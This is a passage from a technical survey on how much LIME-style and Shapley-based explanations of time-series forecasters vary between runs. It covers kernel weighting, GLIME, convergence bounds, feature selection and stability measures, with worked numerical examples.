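Segments 3 and 4 have the same target value, so their estimated order is random at any sample size. A ranked chart will still show one above the other, and two analysts using different samples can disagree about which is more important even though the two segments are equally important.

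These figures are large-sample approximations for masks drawn with replacement. The 50 per cent is exact by symmetry, but the other figures are somewhat too low for small samples. A second-order correction raises the 12 per cent at n = 25 to about 15 per cent and hardly changes the figure at n = 100.

A linear surrogate can fit well overall and still rank the segments wrongly. For this forecaster, the surrogate has an R² of 0.92 over all masks, yet with 25 masks it often gets the ranking wrong. R² compares the misfit with the total variation in the output, most of which comes from segment 1, but the ranking of segments 2 and 3 depends on how large the misfit is relative to the gap between those two.

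Attributions vary more from run to run when more segments interact. An interaction of size c between two segments adds c²/16 to s², and under uniform masks the contributions of different pairs add up. If a window has 20 segments and each neighbouring pair has an interaction of 3, the 19 pairs give s = 3.27. With 1,000 masks, each attribution has a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.05 for a single such pair.

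### How kernel weights shrink the sample

A kernel-weighted sample can contain much less information than its size suggests, and Tan and colleagues argue that this is a main source of LIME's instability. Their kernel gives a mask with h hidden segments the weight exp(−h/σ²), and they take σ = 0.25 as the default width for images. A mask that hides one segment then has weight e⁻¹⁶, or about 10⁻⁷. A typical mask over 20 segments hides ten and has weight around 10⁻⁷⁰.

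Masks close to the original are also very rare. Of the 1,048,576 possible masks over 20 segments, only 21 hide at most one segment, so a sample of 1,000 has about a 2 per cent chance of including any of them. Code based on the original LIME library adds the unmasked window as the first sample, so usually that window has weight 1 and the other 999 have almost none.

A common way to measure this loss is the effective sample size,

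ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where w is the weight of each sample. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) treats it as a widely used rule of thumb. It equals n when all weights are equal and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. For uniform masks with the kernel of Tan and colleagues, it is roughly n times ((1 + q)² / (2 + 2q²))ᵈ, where q = exp(−1/σ²). For 1,000 masks this gives:

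| Kernel width σ | ESS with 4 segments | ESS with 20 segments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63 | about 1 |
| 0.5 | 72 | about 1 |
| 1 | 461 | 21 |
| 5 | 998 | 992 |

Effective sample size (ESS) does not account for what the samples contain, so a high ESS does not show that the attributions are accurate, though a low one is still a warning. The 63 effective samples in the first row are all copies of the unmasked window, so they give no information about how the segments differ. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) makes the general point that a weighted sample can suit one calculation and be disastrous for another.

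Small weights also leave the surrogate at the mercy of its penalty. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, write the penalised fit as a weighted average of a prior guess, which is zero in ordinary LIME, and the estimate from the data. For a single segment, visible half the time, whose n samples all have weight w, the data's share is about

(nw/2) / (λ + nw/2)

where λ is the strength of the penalty, typically 1. With 1,000 samples of weight 1, the share is 99.8 per cent. With weights of 10⁻⁷, it is 0.005 per cent, so the attribution is close to zero whatever the model does.

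Shrinking the attributions can make an unstable explanation look stable. If the penalty divides every attribution by 1,000, it also divides the standard deviations by 1,000, but the ranking changes just as often.

### The collapse depends on the distance measure

The weights become this small because Tan and colleagues set the distance between a mask and the full window to be Euclidean, which they describe as LIME's recommendation for images. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, analyse the software's default, which is cosine distance. It depends on the fraction of segments hidden rather than the number, and can never exceed 1. The same width of 0.25 then gives very different weights for a window with 20 segments:

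| Hidden segments | Weight with Euclidean distance | Weight with cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.995 |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.50 |
| 19 | 10⁻¹³² | 0.008 |

With cosine distance, the effective sample size is close to 90 per cent of the number of masks. A width of 0.25 therefore means little without the distance measure. Schlegel and colleagues mention "local weighting" in TS-MULE but give neither a distance nor a width, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether its weights collapse.

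DIANNA's explainer for time series also uses cosine distance by default, with a kernel equivalent to a width of 0.25. But it measures the distance between the masked and original readings rather than between masks, so the weights depend on the data. If a series varies little around a high average, such as air pressure in hectopascals, replacing segments with the mean barely changes the angle between the two series, and nearly every sample has a weight close to 1. The user can choose Euclidean distance instead, which makes the weights depend on the units. If a mask changes ten readings by 50 units each, the distance is 158 and the default kernel gives a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If the same series were recorded in units 100 times larger, the weight would be almost 1.

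DEEL, which publishes the Xplique explanation toolkit, warns in its documentation that the kernel width has to grow with the size of the input, or all the similarities end up near zero. Xplique's default is a width of 45 with Euclidean distance and 150 samples.

Moderate weighting can also change which segments are hard to rank. In the four-segment example with σ = 1 and the Euclidean kernel, segments 3 and 4 have target values of 2.19, now above segment 2's value of 2. The standard deviation of segment 3's score is about 1.58/√n, close to the unweighted 1.5/√n, but its gap to segment 2 shrinks from 0.5 to 0.19. With 100 masks, segments 2 and 3 are ranked in the wrong order in about 17 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent without weights.

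### GLIME

The solution that Tan and colleagues propose is to draw the masks that matter more often, so that no weights are needed. Their framework, GLIME, lets the user choose the distribution from which samples come. One version, GLIME-Binomial, keeps each segment independently with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

and gives every sample the same weight. This is 73 per cent for σ = 1 and 51 per cent for σ = 5. Without a penalty, GLIME-Binomial has the same target values as LIME with the corresponding kernel, since drawing a mask twice as often has the same effect in the long run as doubling its weight.

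The penalty needs rescaling because its effect depends on the average weight of the samples. With 20 segments and σ = 0.25, the average weight over all masks is about one in a million. A penalty of 1 in LIME therefore corresponds to a penalty of about a million in GLIME-Binomial. LIME software keeps the penalty fixed as n grows, so the penalty's influence eventually disappears and the two methods converge to the same attributions. This happens only at sample sizes far larger than those used in practice.

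#### The convergence theorems

Tan and colleagues prove how many samples are enough to bring the whole list of attributions within a distance ε of the target values with probability at least 1 − δ. For LIME, the number is of the order of

ε⁻² · d⁹ · 2^(8d) · e^(8/σ²) · log(4d/δ)

and for GLIME-Binomial

ε⁻² · d⁵ · e^(4/σ²) · log(4d/δ)

In both cases, halving the permitted error takes four times as many samples, in line with the 1/√n in the variance formula. The main difference is that only LIME's requirement includes the factor 2^(8d), which multiplies it by 256 for each additional segment. The proof in the paper's appendix gives a smaller requirement for LIME, with d⁵, 2^(4d) and e^(4/σ²), but this still grows exponentially with the number of segments.

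The theorems give sufficient numbers of samples, but fewer may be enough, so a larger number for LIME does not prove that LIME needs more samples than GLIME-Binomial. The formulas also do not help in choosing n. At σ = 0.25, the factor e^(4/σ²) is about 6 × 10²⁷, so even the GLIME-Binomial guarantee requires an impossible number of samples. Garreau and Mardaoui's corresponding result for LIME with cosine distance contains d⁷ but no term exponential in d, which is consistent with the much milder weights in that version.

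In the four-segment example with σ = 1, the variance formula gives segment 3's score a variance of about 2.5/n with weighted uniform masks and 3.7/n with GLIME-Binomial. The older method has the lower variance here because GLIME-Binomial hides each segment only 27 per cent of the time, so its samples give less information about the forecast without that segment. If the window has 16 more segments that don't affect the forecast, the variance stays at 3.7/n with GLIME-Binomial but rises to about 55/n with weighted uniform masks. GLIME-Binomial then needs about a fifteenth as many samples for the same variance. In this example, its advantage starts at seven segments and grows quickly as more are added.

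#### The image results

Tan and colleagues tested the methods by explaining the output of ResNet18, an image classifier, on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten seeds per photograph. To measure agreement between two runs, they took the 20 highest-scoring regions from each and divided the number of regions in both lists by the number in at least one. At σ = 0.25, LIME's agreement reached only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, so two runs shared about 11 of their top 20 regions. On one photograph, agreement was below 0.4 with 16,384 samples.

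They then removed parts of LIME to find the cause. At σ = 0.25 and 0.5, removing the kernel weights improved agreement markedly, while removing the penalty improved it only a little. When nearly all weights are close to zero, too few samples have enough weight to determine the coefficients, so the fit is unstable with or without a penalty. At σ = 1 and 5, neither change made much difference.

GLIME-Gauss, another version, adds normally distributed noise to the input and hides nothing, so it does not need a replacement value. The agreement for the two versions was:

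| Kernel width σ | GLIME-Binomial, 128 samples | GLIME-Binomial, 1,024 samples | GLIME-Gauss, 128 samples | GLIME-Gauss, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.872 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 0.596 | 0.772 | 0.875 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.725 | 0.883 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.865 | 0.910 |

The near-perfect agreement of GLIME-Binomial at σ = 0.25 is weak evidence that the explanations had converged. According to the formula, the method hides each segment only about once in nine million draws at this setting. A run with 1,024 samples and 20 segments would almost always consist of 1,024 copies of the original image, and the fit would give every segment the same score. Runs would then agree because none of them contained any information about the segments. The measured agreement was 0.952 rather than 1, which suggests that the code behaves a little differently from the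 formula.

The row for σ = 5 is more informative because all samples count almost equally, so the weights cannot explain the variation. Two runs with 1,024 samples still shared only about 16 of their top 20 regions. The 4s²/n formula predicts this kind of variation for a model with many interactions and many regions of similar importance.

GLIME-Gauss was more stable than GLIME-Binomial at every width except 0.25, but switching to it from LIME also changes what the attributions measure. LIME masks regions of the input, so its attributions measure how the output changes when a whole region is missing. GLIME-Gauss makes small random changes to the input instead. With unlimited samples and no penalty, its regression returns the model's gradient averaged over the neighbourhood, which measures how the output responds to slightly different readings.

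Tan and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations from 1 to 5, in two experiments with ten participants each. For correct predictions, participants rated how well the explanation matched their own understanding, and the average was 2.96 for LIME and 3.37 for GLIME. For incorrect predictions, participants rated how much the explanation helped them understand the error, and the average was 2.33 for LIME and 3.42 for GLIME. The groups were small, and an explanation can match people's intuition without describing the model correctly.

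### What the scores converge to

More samples bring the attributions closer to their target values, but those may not be what the user expects. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived these values for the version of LIME used on numerical tables, assuming that the model is linear. This version samples new values for each feature, and the surrogate's inputs show only whether each value falls in the same range as the original. They proved that the surrogate's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of samples n grows, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n, and that each fixed value is proportional to the model's slope for that feature.

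The constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg used the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both features matter equally. With a width of 1, the coefficients converged to about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second coefficient became zero, so the second feature disappeared from the explanation. All 20 runs could produce this same result, because it comes from the target value rather than the sample.

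Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis is closer to TS-MULE because LIME for images also keeps or hides whole regions. When the kernel is wide enough for all masks to count equally, the target value of region i is

2 × ( average output with region i visible − average output over all masks )

They also considered a detector that returns 1 only if all of p regions are visible. Each region's coefficient then converges to about 1/2^(p−1). In five runs of 1,000 samples on a handwritten digit, the coefficients were close to the predicted values. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives similar formulas for LIME applied to words.

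Combining this result with the variance formula shows how hard it is to measure an effect spread over many segments. For such a detector with uniform masks, s² is 2⁻ᵖ − (p + 1)4⁻ᵖ. With 1,000 masks this gives:

| Segments that must all be visible | Target value of each | Standard deviation with 1,000 masks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

With ten segments, the random error is as large as the score. Only about one mask in 1,000 keeps all ten segments visible, so in some runs the detector responds only to the original window.

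### How feature selection magnifies small differences

Many explainers report only a few segments and set the scores of the rest to zero, so a small change in a score can make a segment appear in the explanation or disappear from it. They often choose the segments with Lasso, a regression that penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients, which makes some of them exactly zero.

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) analyses an algorithm for Lasso that adds features one at a time. At each step, it picks the feature most strongly correlated with the part of the output that the surrogate has not yet explained. If two features have nearly equal correlations, the random sample determines which one is picked. Picking a different feature changes what is left to explain, which can change later picks too.

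Zhou and colleagues use a single run to estimate the chance that the two leading correlations would swap order in a repeated run. Let D be the difference between these correlations and v the variance of the n sample terms whose average is D. In a repeated run, the difference is approximately normally distributed around D with variance 2v/n, with the factor of 2 because both runs have sampling error. They use this calculation to decide when to draw more samples.

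In one demonstration of the problem, a single prediction from a random forest trained on breast cancer data was explained 100 times, with 1,000 samples per run and five features selected each time. Only three features appeared in every run, and those three were not always selected in the same order.

Suppose the explainer in the four-segment example keeps only the two segments with the largest scores. With 25 masks, segment 3 or 4 displaces segment 2 from the top two in about 20 per cent of runs, and the reported score of segment 2 then drops from around 2 to exactly 0. Without this selection, the standard deviation of that score would be only 0.3.

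Selection also makes the remaining scores less precise if the explainer refits the surrogate using only the selected segments. When segments 3 and 4 are left out, their whole contribution becomes part of the misfit, and s rises from 0.75 to 1.30. The standard deviation of the scores of segments 1 and 2 then rises from 1.5/√n to 2.6/√n, so the explainer needs about three times as many masks to score them as precisely as before.

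### What is different about time series

The experiments described so far used images, text and tables. The discussion below applies the same formulas to time series, and its conclusions are inferences that these studies did not test.

#### Many segments

A forecasting window can easily have dozens of segments, especially with several variables. For example, seven variables with ten segments each give 70. Schlegel and colleagues note that some of their segmentation methods produce more segments than uniform segmentation, including very short ones, and suggest setting a minimum segment length.

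The number of segments, d, matters even though it does not appear in 4s²/n. More segments allow more interactions, which increase s, and leave smaller gaps between neighbouring scores in the ranking. The formula also assumes that n is much larger than d. As a rough rule from ordinary regression, the variance is about n/(n − d) times 4s²/n. With 70 segments and 100 masks, the variance is more than three times what the formula gives.

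#### Neighbouring segments with similar information

Adjacent segments often contain the same information for the model, because readings usually change little from one hour to the next. But the inputs to the surrogate are the masks, and the explainer hides each segment independently of its neighbours, however similar their readings are. The similarity therefore does not make the surrogate's coefficients unstable the way similar inputs do in ordinary regression, where the fit cannot separate their effects.

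Similar segments cause variation because they interact. Suppose a forecast rises by 3 when the input includes segment 3, segment 4 or both, because either one is enough to show the recent level of the series. The contribution is 3(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄). Both segments have a target value of 1.5 and the misfit is 0.75 in size, the same as when the model needed both segments. The attributions therefore don't show which case applies, and in both cases either segment is equally likely to rank above the other.

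If any one of five segments is enough to produce the effect, each gets only a sixteenth of it. The level of the series may then influence the forecast most, even though none of the five scores looks large. Merging the five would give the merged segment the full effect and remove this source of misfit, but the explanation would no longer show which part of it mattered.

#### Unrealistic replacements

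*LIMESegment*, which adapts LIME to time series classification, raises the open questions of how to perturb a series realistically, what counts as a meaningful segment, and what counts as a nearby series.

Unrealistic replacements can also add to the variation between runs. If zeros replace a segment in a series that is normally around 50, there is an artificial drop wherever a hidden segment meets a visible one. Suppose the model reacts to each such edge by raising its forecast by a. The edge between segments i and i + 1 exists only when exactly one of them is hidden, so its contribution is

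a(zᵢ + zᵢ₊₁ − 2zᵢzᵢ₊₁) = a/2 − 2a(zᵢ − ½)(zᵢ₊₁ − ½)

Under uniform masks, the last term has no linear part, so the edges leave the target values unchanged, but each adds a²/4 to s². If a = 1, the 19 possible edges in a window with 20 segments are enough to give every attribution a standard deviation of 0.14 with 1,000 masks, although the original series contains no such edges. With kernel weights, the last term does have a linear part, so the edges change the target values as well.

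Replacing masked readings with values that join smoothly with the visible ones, such as by linear interpolation, should reduce this variation. An analyst could check by running the same masks with zeros and with interpolation, then comparing the residuals of the two surrogates. Smaller residuals would mean less variation between runs for the same number of masks, though the target values could also change.

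## How to measure variation between runs

The variance formula predicts run-to-run variation from a single run, but it assumes uniform masks, no penalty and no feature selection. Most real explainers break at least one of these assumptions, so the analyst has to rerun the explainer and compare the results.

### Rerunning the explainer

Only the explainer's random draws should change between runs, so every run should load the same trained forecaster, window, segment boundaries and replacement values from saved files. Hwang and colleagues draw new background rows with each explainer seed, which changes the value being estimated as well as the estimate. Keeping the rows fixed isolates the effect of the masks. If the software normally draws new rows each time, a separate batch of runs can show how much variation this adds.

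The next step is to run the explainer once with each seed from a list chosen in advance, and compare every pair of runs. R runs give R(R − 1)/2 pairs. The comparison needs many windows because the forecaster may be nearly additive on one and have many interactions on another.

To measure the effect of retraining, train several copies of the forecaster with different model seeds. If the explainer setting stays fixed, as in the design of Hwang and colleagues, the result may depend on that setting. A more expensive design explains each copy R times with new explainer seeds. The variance of the copies' average scores is then approximately

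(variance from retraining) + (variance from the explainer) / R

Suppose five retrained copies of a model are each explained ten times. A segment's score has a variance of 0.09 within a copy, and the five copies' average scores have a variance of 0.05. Because each average covers ten runs, the explainer contributes 0.09/10 = 0.009 of that 0.05, and retraining accounts for the remaining 0.041. The standard deviations are then 0.30 for the explainer and 0.20 for retraining, although five copies give only a rough estimate of the retraining figure.

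### How many reruns are enough

Published studies differ widely in how many runs they use. Hwang and colleagues used five, *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) used ten, Conti and colleagues used 50 on each of 50 inputs, and Zhao and colleagues used 200. The table shows what you can conclude about one window from these numbers of runs. The third column is for normally distributed scores, and the last column applies when the same segment ranked first in every run.

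| Runs | Pairs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured one (95% interval) | Highest plausible share of runs with a different top segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 45% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 26% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.84 to 1.25 | 6% |
| 200 | 19,900 | 0.91 to 1.11 | 1.5% |

Five runs will usually expose severe instability. If two segments are equally likely to rank first, all five runs agree only 6 per cent of the time. But five matching runs are weak evidence that an explanation is stable. Five runs form ten pairs, but these provide less evidence than ten independent comparisons would, because the pairs share runs. A single unusual run appears in four of the ten.

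Fewer runs per window are acceptable when averaging over many windows. Conti and colleagues found that their results for LIME and SHAP changed little with the number of runs, except on one dataset, where using five runs overestimated stability. Computing time often limits the number of runs. Visani and colleagues calculated their indices for one loan applicant in about 11 seconds on a laptop, while Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a GPU for a single run over 9,000 borrowers.

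### Measures based on the size of the scores

The simplest measure is the standard deviation of each segment's score over the runs,

sᵢ = √( Σ (bᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ − b̄ᵢ)² / (R − 1) )

where bᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ is the score of segment i in run r and b̄ᵢ is its average. It is in the units of the forecast, so a reader can judge whether it matters. It does not show whether two segments change places, since that also depends on the gap between them and on whether their errors move together. The standard deviation of the difference between the two scores answers that question directly.

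The relative standard deviation, sᵢ/|b̄ᵢ|, can be compared between forecasts in different units, but it becomes very large when the average score is near zero. In the four-segment example with 25 masks, every score has a standard deviation of 0.30, which is 7.5 per cent of segment 1's score and 20 per cent of segment 3's. A segment with the same standard deviation but an average score of 0.01 would have a relative standard deviation of 3,000 per cent. Dividing by a common quantity, such as the total change in the forecast when all segments are visible, avoids this problem.

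Cosine similarity compares two whole lists of scores, a and b:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / ( √(Σ aᵢ²) · √(Σ bᵢ²) )

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the lists are proportional, so it doesn't show whether every score has doubled from one run to the next. It also depends mostly on the largest scores. Suppose two runs on the four-segment example return (4.1, 2.2, 1.3, 1.6) and (3.8, 1.7, 1.9, 1.4). Their cosine similarity is 0.987, mostly because both give segment 1 a score of about 4, even though the second-highest score belongs to segment 2 in the first run and segment 3 in the second.

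Cosine similarity is even less informative when all scores are positive and similar in size. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, studied scores for how much each feature contributes to the uncertainty of a prediction. Their repeatability score compares one explanation u with M reruns:

repeatability = (1/M) Σ sim(u, uᵐ)

where sim is either cosine similarity or Spearman's rank correlation. On wine data with 11 features, explanations based on sampled Shapley values scored 0.964 by cosine and 0.005 by Spearman in one setting. The scores were spread almost evenly over the features, with an entropy of 2.378 against a maximum of 2.398. Nearly even lists have a high cosine similarity whatever their order, which probably explains the gap.

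The repeatability score also depends on whether the reference explanation is typical, because it does not compare the reruns with each other. In this application, the model itself makes random draws, so even deterministic explainers scored slightly below 1.

### Measures based on the ranking

Spearman's correlation compares the positions of the segments in two rankings. Without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ Dᵢ² / (d(d² − 1))

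where Dᵢ is the difference between segment i's two positions and d is the number of segments. The two runs above have ρ = 0.4. Spearman gives a change at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as one at the top. If a window has 20 segments, of which three matter and 17 have scores near zero, the order of the 17 is mostly noise. Even if the top three never change, ρ then averages only 0.39. If instead only the top two swap places, it is 0.998. The correlation is also undefined when all the scores in a run are equal. Schiller and colleagues set it to 1 if the two lists were identical and 0 otherwise.

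Kendall's W summarises all R rankings in one number. Add up each segment's positions over the runs, and let S be the sum of squared deviations of these totals from their average. Then

W = 12S / (R²(d³ − d))

Kendall's W is 1 when all rankings agree and averages 1/R when the rankings from R runs are random. A value of 0.5 is therefore the average expected by chance with two runs, but it indicates substantial agreement with 200.

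Like Spearman, W ignores which positions change. Zhao and colleagues add a measure that divides the variance of each feature's position by the mean position, then weights the result by the feature's average importance. In their example of three runs and four features, only the two least important features swap places, giving a W of 0.91 and a weighted measure of 0.005. If the two most important features had swapped in one run instead, W would still be 0.91, but the weighted measure would be about 0.22.

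The top-k Jaccard distance is 1 minus the agreement measure that Tan and colleagues used for their top 20 regions:

1 − (segments in both top-k sets) / (segments in at least one)

For the two runs above, the top-two sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. They share one of three distinct segments, so the distance is 0.67. The measure ignores the order within each set and depends heavily on k. With k = 2, the distance settles at zero once the explainer draws enough masks, but with k = 3 it never does, because segments 3 and 4 are tied. Calculating the distance for several values of k is therefore better than choosing one.

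Rank-biased overlap takes the order into account and gives more weight to the top. Let A_ℓ be the share of segments that two rankings have in common in their first ℓ places. Hwang and colleagues use

(1 − p) Σ pˡ⁻¹ A_ℓ + pᵈ

with p = 1 − 1/d and the sum running over ℓ = 1 to d. The two runs score 0.86. This sounds high, but two complete rankings always contain the same segments by the last place. For four segments, a ranking and its exact reverse still score 0.52.

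Hwang and colleagues rank features by the absolute value of their scores. Under this method, a segment that raises the forecast by 2 in one run and lowers it by 2 in another keeps the same rank, so the analyst should count sign changes separately.

### The VSI and CSI indices

Visani and colleagues designed two indices for cases where LIME reports only some of the features. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over pairs of runs. If the explainer keeps two segments, the runs above have a VSI of 50 per cent. The index does not use the scores, and it is always 100 per cent if the explainer keeps every segment.

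The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the scores of the selected features between runs. Each score has a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated with a formula for weighted, penalised regression. The CSI is the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, calculated for each feature and then averaged over the features. Visani and colleagues used overlap because the usual test for equal coefficients fails when the regression has a penalty.

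The CSI can be high even when the scores vary a lot, because wide intervals overlap easily. Suppose the formula gives the correct standard error σ. Two intervals then fail to overlap only if the scores differ by more than 3.92σ, which happens in about 0.6 per cent of pairs. The CSI is therefore about 99 per cent with either 25 masks or 25,000, even though the scores vary about 32 times as much with 25. A low CSI mainly indicates that the explainer varies more than its regression formula predicts.

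### Whether two segments can be told apart

Conti and colleagues ask whether the ranking of two features is reliable, given how much their scores vary. They estimate the distribution of each feature's scores over the runs and measure the separation between two distributions p and q as

1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

This is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, it equals 2 − 1/Φ(z), where z is the gap between the means divided by 2σ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

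In the four-segment example, the separation between segments 2 and 3 is 0.75 with 25 masks and 0.95 with 100. Conti and colleagues require at least 0.9. For normal distributions, a separation of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of 2.67σ. With that gap, a single run puts the two segments in the wrong order about 3 per cent of the time.

They call an explanation k-stable if the features in its first k places are all separated from one another, and report the largest such k. In tests with known importances, this number fell as the importances moved closer together, as intended. But the definition does not require the feature in place k to be separated from the one in place k + 1. With 25 masks, the example is 2-stable because segments 1 and 2 are far apart, yet segment 3 or 4 takes second place in about 20 per cent of runs. With 100 masks, it is 3-stable, although segments 3 and 4 are about equally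 likely to take third place.

A variant in the paper's appendix avoids this by checking that every feature in a group is separated from every feature outside it. With 100 masks, it would accept segments 1 and 2 as the top group and reject any group of three. It can also accept a larger group after rejecting a smaller one. For LIME on a customer churn dataset, the top four features passed for about 30 per cent of inputs and the top six for about 60 per cent.

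Both versions can fail when one score varies much more than another. If two features have the same average score but one has 12 times the standard deviation of the other, the separation exceeds 0.9 even though each is equally likely to rank first. Conti and colleagues tested the measure on tabular data and left time series to future work.

### What counts as a large difference

The interpretation of a Jaccard distance depends on the number of segments. Two random rankings of four segments have an average top-two distance of 0.61, so a distance of 0.67 is no better than chance. For 20 segments, the random average is 0.93, so 0.67 indicates more agreement than expected by chance.

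The next table compares the two runs this way. The last column shows the average result if the second run's scores were assigned to the segments at random.

| Measure | The two runs | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.987 | 0.83 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.40 | 0 |
| Kendall's W | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Top-two Jaccard distance | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.86 | 0.68 |
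| VSI, two segments kept | 50% | 50% |

Beating random assignment is a low standard, since even a poor explainer usually finds the most important segment. Hwang and colleagues use a stricter comparison, the Mallows model, in which both rankings are noisy copies of one true ranking. The probability of a copy is proportional to qᵐ, where m is the number of pairs of features in the wrong order, so a small q keeps the copies close to the true ranking. Hwang and colleagues simulate 20,000 pairs of copies for each of q = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and use the smallest of the three average distances as their threshold.

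For the top two of four segments, these values of q give average distances of 0.35, 0.43 and 0.50. In the example with 25 masks, about 34 per cent of pairs of runs have different top-two sets, and the average distance is 0.23. The example is therefore more stable than the Mallows model on average, and the pair in the table is unusually bad. Hwang and colleagues report the share of pairs above the threshold instead of the average distance. Changing even one member gives a distance of 0.67, which is above the threshold, so that share would be about 34 per cent here.

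For differences in the size of the scores, they use a Dirichlet model, which divides a fixed total T among the features at random. On average, r leading features receive a share ρ of the total, and a larger κ means less variation. The expected squared distance between two such lists is

2T²/(κ + 1) · ( 1 − ρ²/r − (1 − ρ)²/(d − r) )

With ten features, T = 0.4, r = 3, ρ = 0.7 and κ = 10, the typical distance is about 0.15. Hwang and colleagues chose T to match the average in their data, where the outputs are probabilities, so a forecast in megawatts needs a different value. They also chose the central values of q and κ to resemble the variation they observed. Exceeding these thresholds therefore does not establish statistical significance, as they acknowledge.

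### Comparing segments rather than time steps

TS-MULE copies each segment's score to all of its time steps, so long segments count more than short ones if the analyst compares the runs step by step. Suppose the four segments cover 1, 3, 7 and 13 steps, as exponential segmentation might produce in a 24-step window. Spearman's correlation between the two runs is 0.4 across the four segments but −0.37 across the 24 steps. Both calculations use the same scores, but segments 3 and 4, which swap places, account for 20 of the 24 values in the second.

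Copying also creates ties. The top eight steps in the first run consist of every step in segments 1 and 2, plus four of the 13 steps in segment 4. Those 13 steps have the same score, so which four are included depends on the sorting routine. A significance test that treats the 24 steps as independent observations will also overstate the evidence, because each run produced only four scores. Calculating every measure on one score per segment avoids these problems.

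### Measuring fidelity as well

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) tested how smoothly explanations change from one time step to the next. One explainer in the test, which returns the same scores for every input, scored a perfect 1.0, but a linear model trained on the features it ranked highest explained none of the variation in the outcome. A gradient-based explainer scored only 0.21, but the features it selected explained 87 per cent of the variation. The test did not involve explainer seeds, but explanations can also agree across reruns without being informative. Conti and colleagues note that arbitrary constants can achieve perfect separation, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a misleading prior guess can make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

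Analysts should therefore measure fidelity, meaning how well the scores describe the model's behaviour, on the same runs. One way is to draw new masks, use the scores to predict the masked forecasts, and compare the predictions with the model's output. For example, if an explainer always gives each of the four segments a score of 2.25, the scores add up to the correct total of 9. But their root-mean-square error over all masks is 1.48, compared with 1.06 for the Shapley values and 0.75 for the best linear fit.

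Another test is to overwrite the highest-scoring parts of the input, as Schlegel and colleagues did. Zhao and colleagues use a gradual version for images, removing features in order of importance and recording how quickly the model's confidence in its original answer falls. Schiller and colleagues consider the unpredictable effect of the replacement values a fundamental limitation of such tests.

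The stability measures are still needed when fidelity is high. With the best intercept for each, the two example runs predict the masked forecasts almost equally well, with typical errors of 0.77 and 0.80, but they rank different segments as the second most important.

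## What experiments with repeated runs have found

The most direct criticism of TS-MULE's stability comes from *PAX-TS*, which presents a competing, deterministic explainer for forecasts. It reports "high instability in the outcomes" of TS-MULE but gives no figures from repeated runs. Its comparison shows one TS-MULE chart for one window of 20 monthly readings from a financial dataset, and omits the number of masks and segments used. Schlegel and colleagues do not report reruns either, so neither paper shows how much the scores vary on a real forecaster.

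Some variation between runs is expected, but how much depends on the settings. For example, a 20-step window cut into five segments has only 32 possible masks, so it is feasible to use all of them instead of sampling.

*PAX-TS* also mistakenly describes TS-MULE as unsuitable for multivariate data (several series recorded together). TS-MULE's full name includes both "multivariate" and "univariate", and Schlegel and colleagues tested it on multivariate datasets. The remark may refer to charts of how each input variable affects each output variable, which the PAX-TS method produces directly. TS-MULE explains one number at a time, so it would need a separate explanation for each output variable.

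Experiments on related explainers give a better idea of how large the variation can be. The simplest is a demonstration in *Advancing Explainability in Multivariate Time Series Classification through Generative Models* (Meng, 2024). A smartwatch recorded the acceleration of its wearer's hand in three directions as they wrote a character, which a classifier identified as "E". Two LIME runs on this prediction highlighted different parts of the movement. This single example shows that the problem occurs with multivariate series, but not how often. Meng attributes part of the instability to altered series that look unlike the training data, which is consistent with the earlier calculation for artificial edges between hidden and visible segments.

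### Long sequences

Bento and colleagues measured the variation for long event histories. They randomly selected 1,000 account histories that a recurrent network had flagged as fraud and ran TimeSHAP ten times at each of several pruning levels, with up to 32,000 masks per run.

Pruning reduces the number of segments before the explainer draws any masks. The algorithm first splits the history into the latest event and everything older, and treats each side as one segment. Two segments have only four masks, so it evaluates all four and calculates the Shapley value of the older side exactly:

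φ_old = ½ ( v(old) − v(none) ) + ½ ( v(all) − v(recent) )

If the size of φ_old is below a chosen tolerance, the algorithm keeps the older events as a single segment from then on. Otherwise it moves the split back by one event and computes φ_old again. Suppose the fraud score is 0.80 with the whole history visible, 0.10 with everything hidden, 0.79 with only the recent events visible and 0.11 with only the older ones visible. Then φ_old is 0.01, which is below a tolerance of 0.025, so the search stops.

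The algorithm makes no random draws, so it cuts a given history in the same place every time. Each new split needs only two new model evaluations, because the all-visible and all-hidden scores do not change. However, opposite effects can cancel. If one old event raises the score by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, their joint attribution may be close to zero, in which case neither event will appear in the explanation.

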